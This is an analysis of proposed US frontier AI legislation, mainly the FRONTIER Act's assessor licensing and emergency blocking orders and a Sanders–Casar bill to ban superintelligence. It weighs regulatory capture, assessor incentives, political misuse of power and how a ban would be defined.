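A regulator that depends on industry for expertise may come to serve the largest companies, and complicated rules may burden their smaller competitors. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office responds that the FRONTIER Act ties its duties to large investments in AI, so small companies are exempt. The spending thresholds do protect small firms, but a developer counts as large only if it also meets a revenue threshold. As under the state laws, a laboratory that had spent billions but sold nothing would therefore escape the main duties. Covering every developer above a high enough level of spending, regardless of revenue, would fix that.

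Industry also doesn't act as if strict oversight simply benefits it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the June draft's audit and data-sharing requirements. Companies may welcome light rules and resist heavy ones, so regulatory capture is more likely to appear in a bill's details than in open support for it.

The think tank FAI argues that private assessors would bring expertise, capacity and competition that a government office lacks. But under the July bill the developer picks its own assessor, so assessors could compete by being lenient. As partial protection, an assessor loses its license if models it approved prove inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This penalty, like the forfeited payments in the model by Bova and colleagues, works only if the government can discover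 what the assessor missed.

The bill also shields licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This protection could draw more firms into a small market, since few would risk a claim for billions of dollars, but it removes another reason for assessors to be thorough. Having the government assign assessors would be a more direct remedy than anything in the July text, and would let the under secretary spread scarce teams across the companies.

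### Political misuse of a power to block

Officials could use a blocking power to punish a company they dislike or help one they favor. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic shows how fast an order can arrive without published evidence. The July FRONTIER Act would restrain such action by requiring an order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The government would have to justify the order. A provisional order would end after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

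The section would also be the federal government's only lawful way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not use export law for that purpose, although it might still use it to restrict a model if it gave a different reason, such as preventing foreign theft.

These protections are incomplete. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales to a mistaken order. The secretary is a political appointee who must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. The bill also defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, which doesn't make clear whether harm must be about to happen or a dangerous ability is enough. If a dangerous ability is enough, an official could stop almost any model that might help with a weapon.

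The secretary could also fail to act for political reasons. An assessor that finds an imminent risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary need not act or explain. Requiring the secretary to give Congress written reasons for refusing to act would make favoritism easier to see. Congress could also give the power to a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms, although it would probably decide more slowly.

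### Developers outside the law

American regulators have little power over companies that operate elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that trades in the United States, which could include a Chinese company selling access to its model, but an order would be hard to enforce against a developer whose model weights anyone can download. A companion to the American AI Security Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, which would protect some users but would not make the models safer.

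The measured gap with China leaves room for reviews that take weeks, especially if companies can keep training meanwhile, but less for the 13-month wait in the capacity example or the SAFE draft's strict limits on growth. The objection about China therefore applies mainly to regimes that are understaffed or restrict research. Like the marginal-risk argument, it is weakest when the risk is loss of control.

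### The case for a ban

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban developing and deploying artificial superintelligence. Their summary, quoted by WLRN, defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. The magazine Reason reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

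Supporters of a ban can argue that licensing works only if someone can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. METR credited the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited capabilities. That protection disappears as models approach superintelligence, and a checklist assessment cannot replace it. An honest regulator would then have to refuse a license, so Congress might as well ban such models by law.

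The difficulty is defining what the ban covers. Models already match or exceed people at many cognitive tasks, so a broad reading could make current products illegal, as Reason argues. A narrow reading might apply only after a company had built the system the ban was meant to prevent. Regulators would also still need capacity, because enforcing a ban requires the same access to training runs, logs and staff as enforcing a license, though they would not have to weigh benefits against risks in each case.

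A permanent ban would also remain in force even if researchers later found a way to show such systems were safe. A prohibition that a regulator could lift on strong evidence would avoid that problem, and would in practice be a license with a very high standard. The proposals are closer than they look on this point. The SAFE draft's limits on growth could halt fully automated research without having to define superintelligence, and Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.
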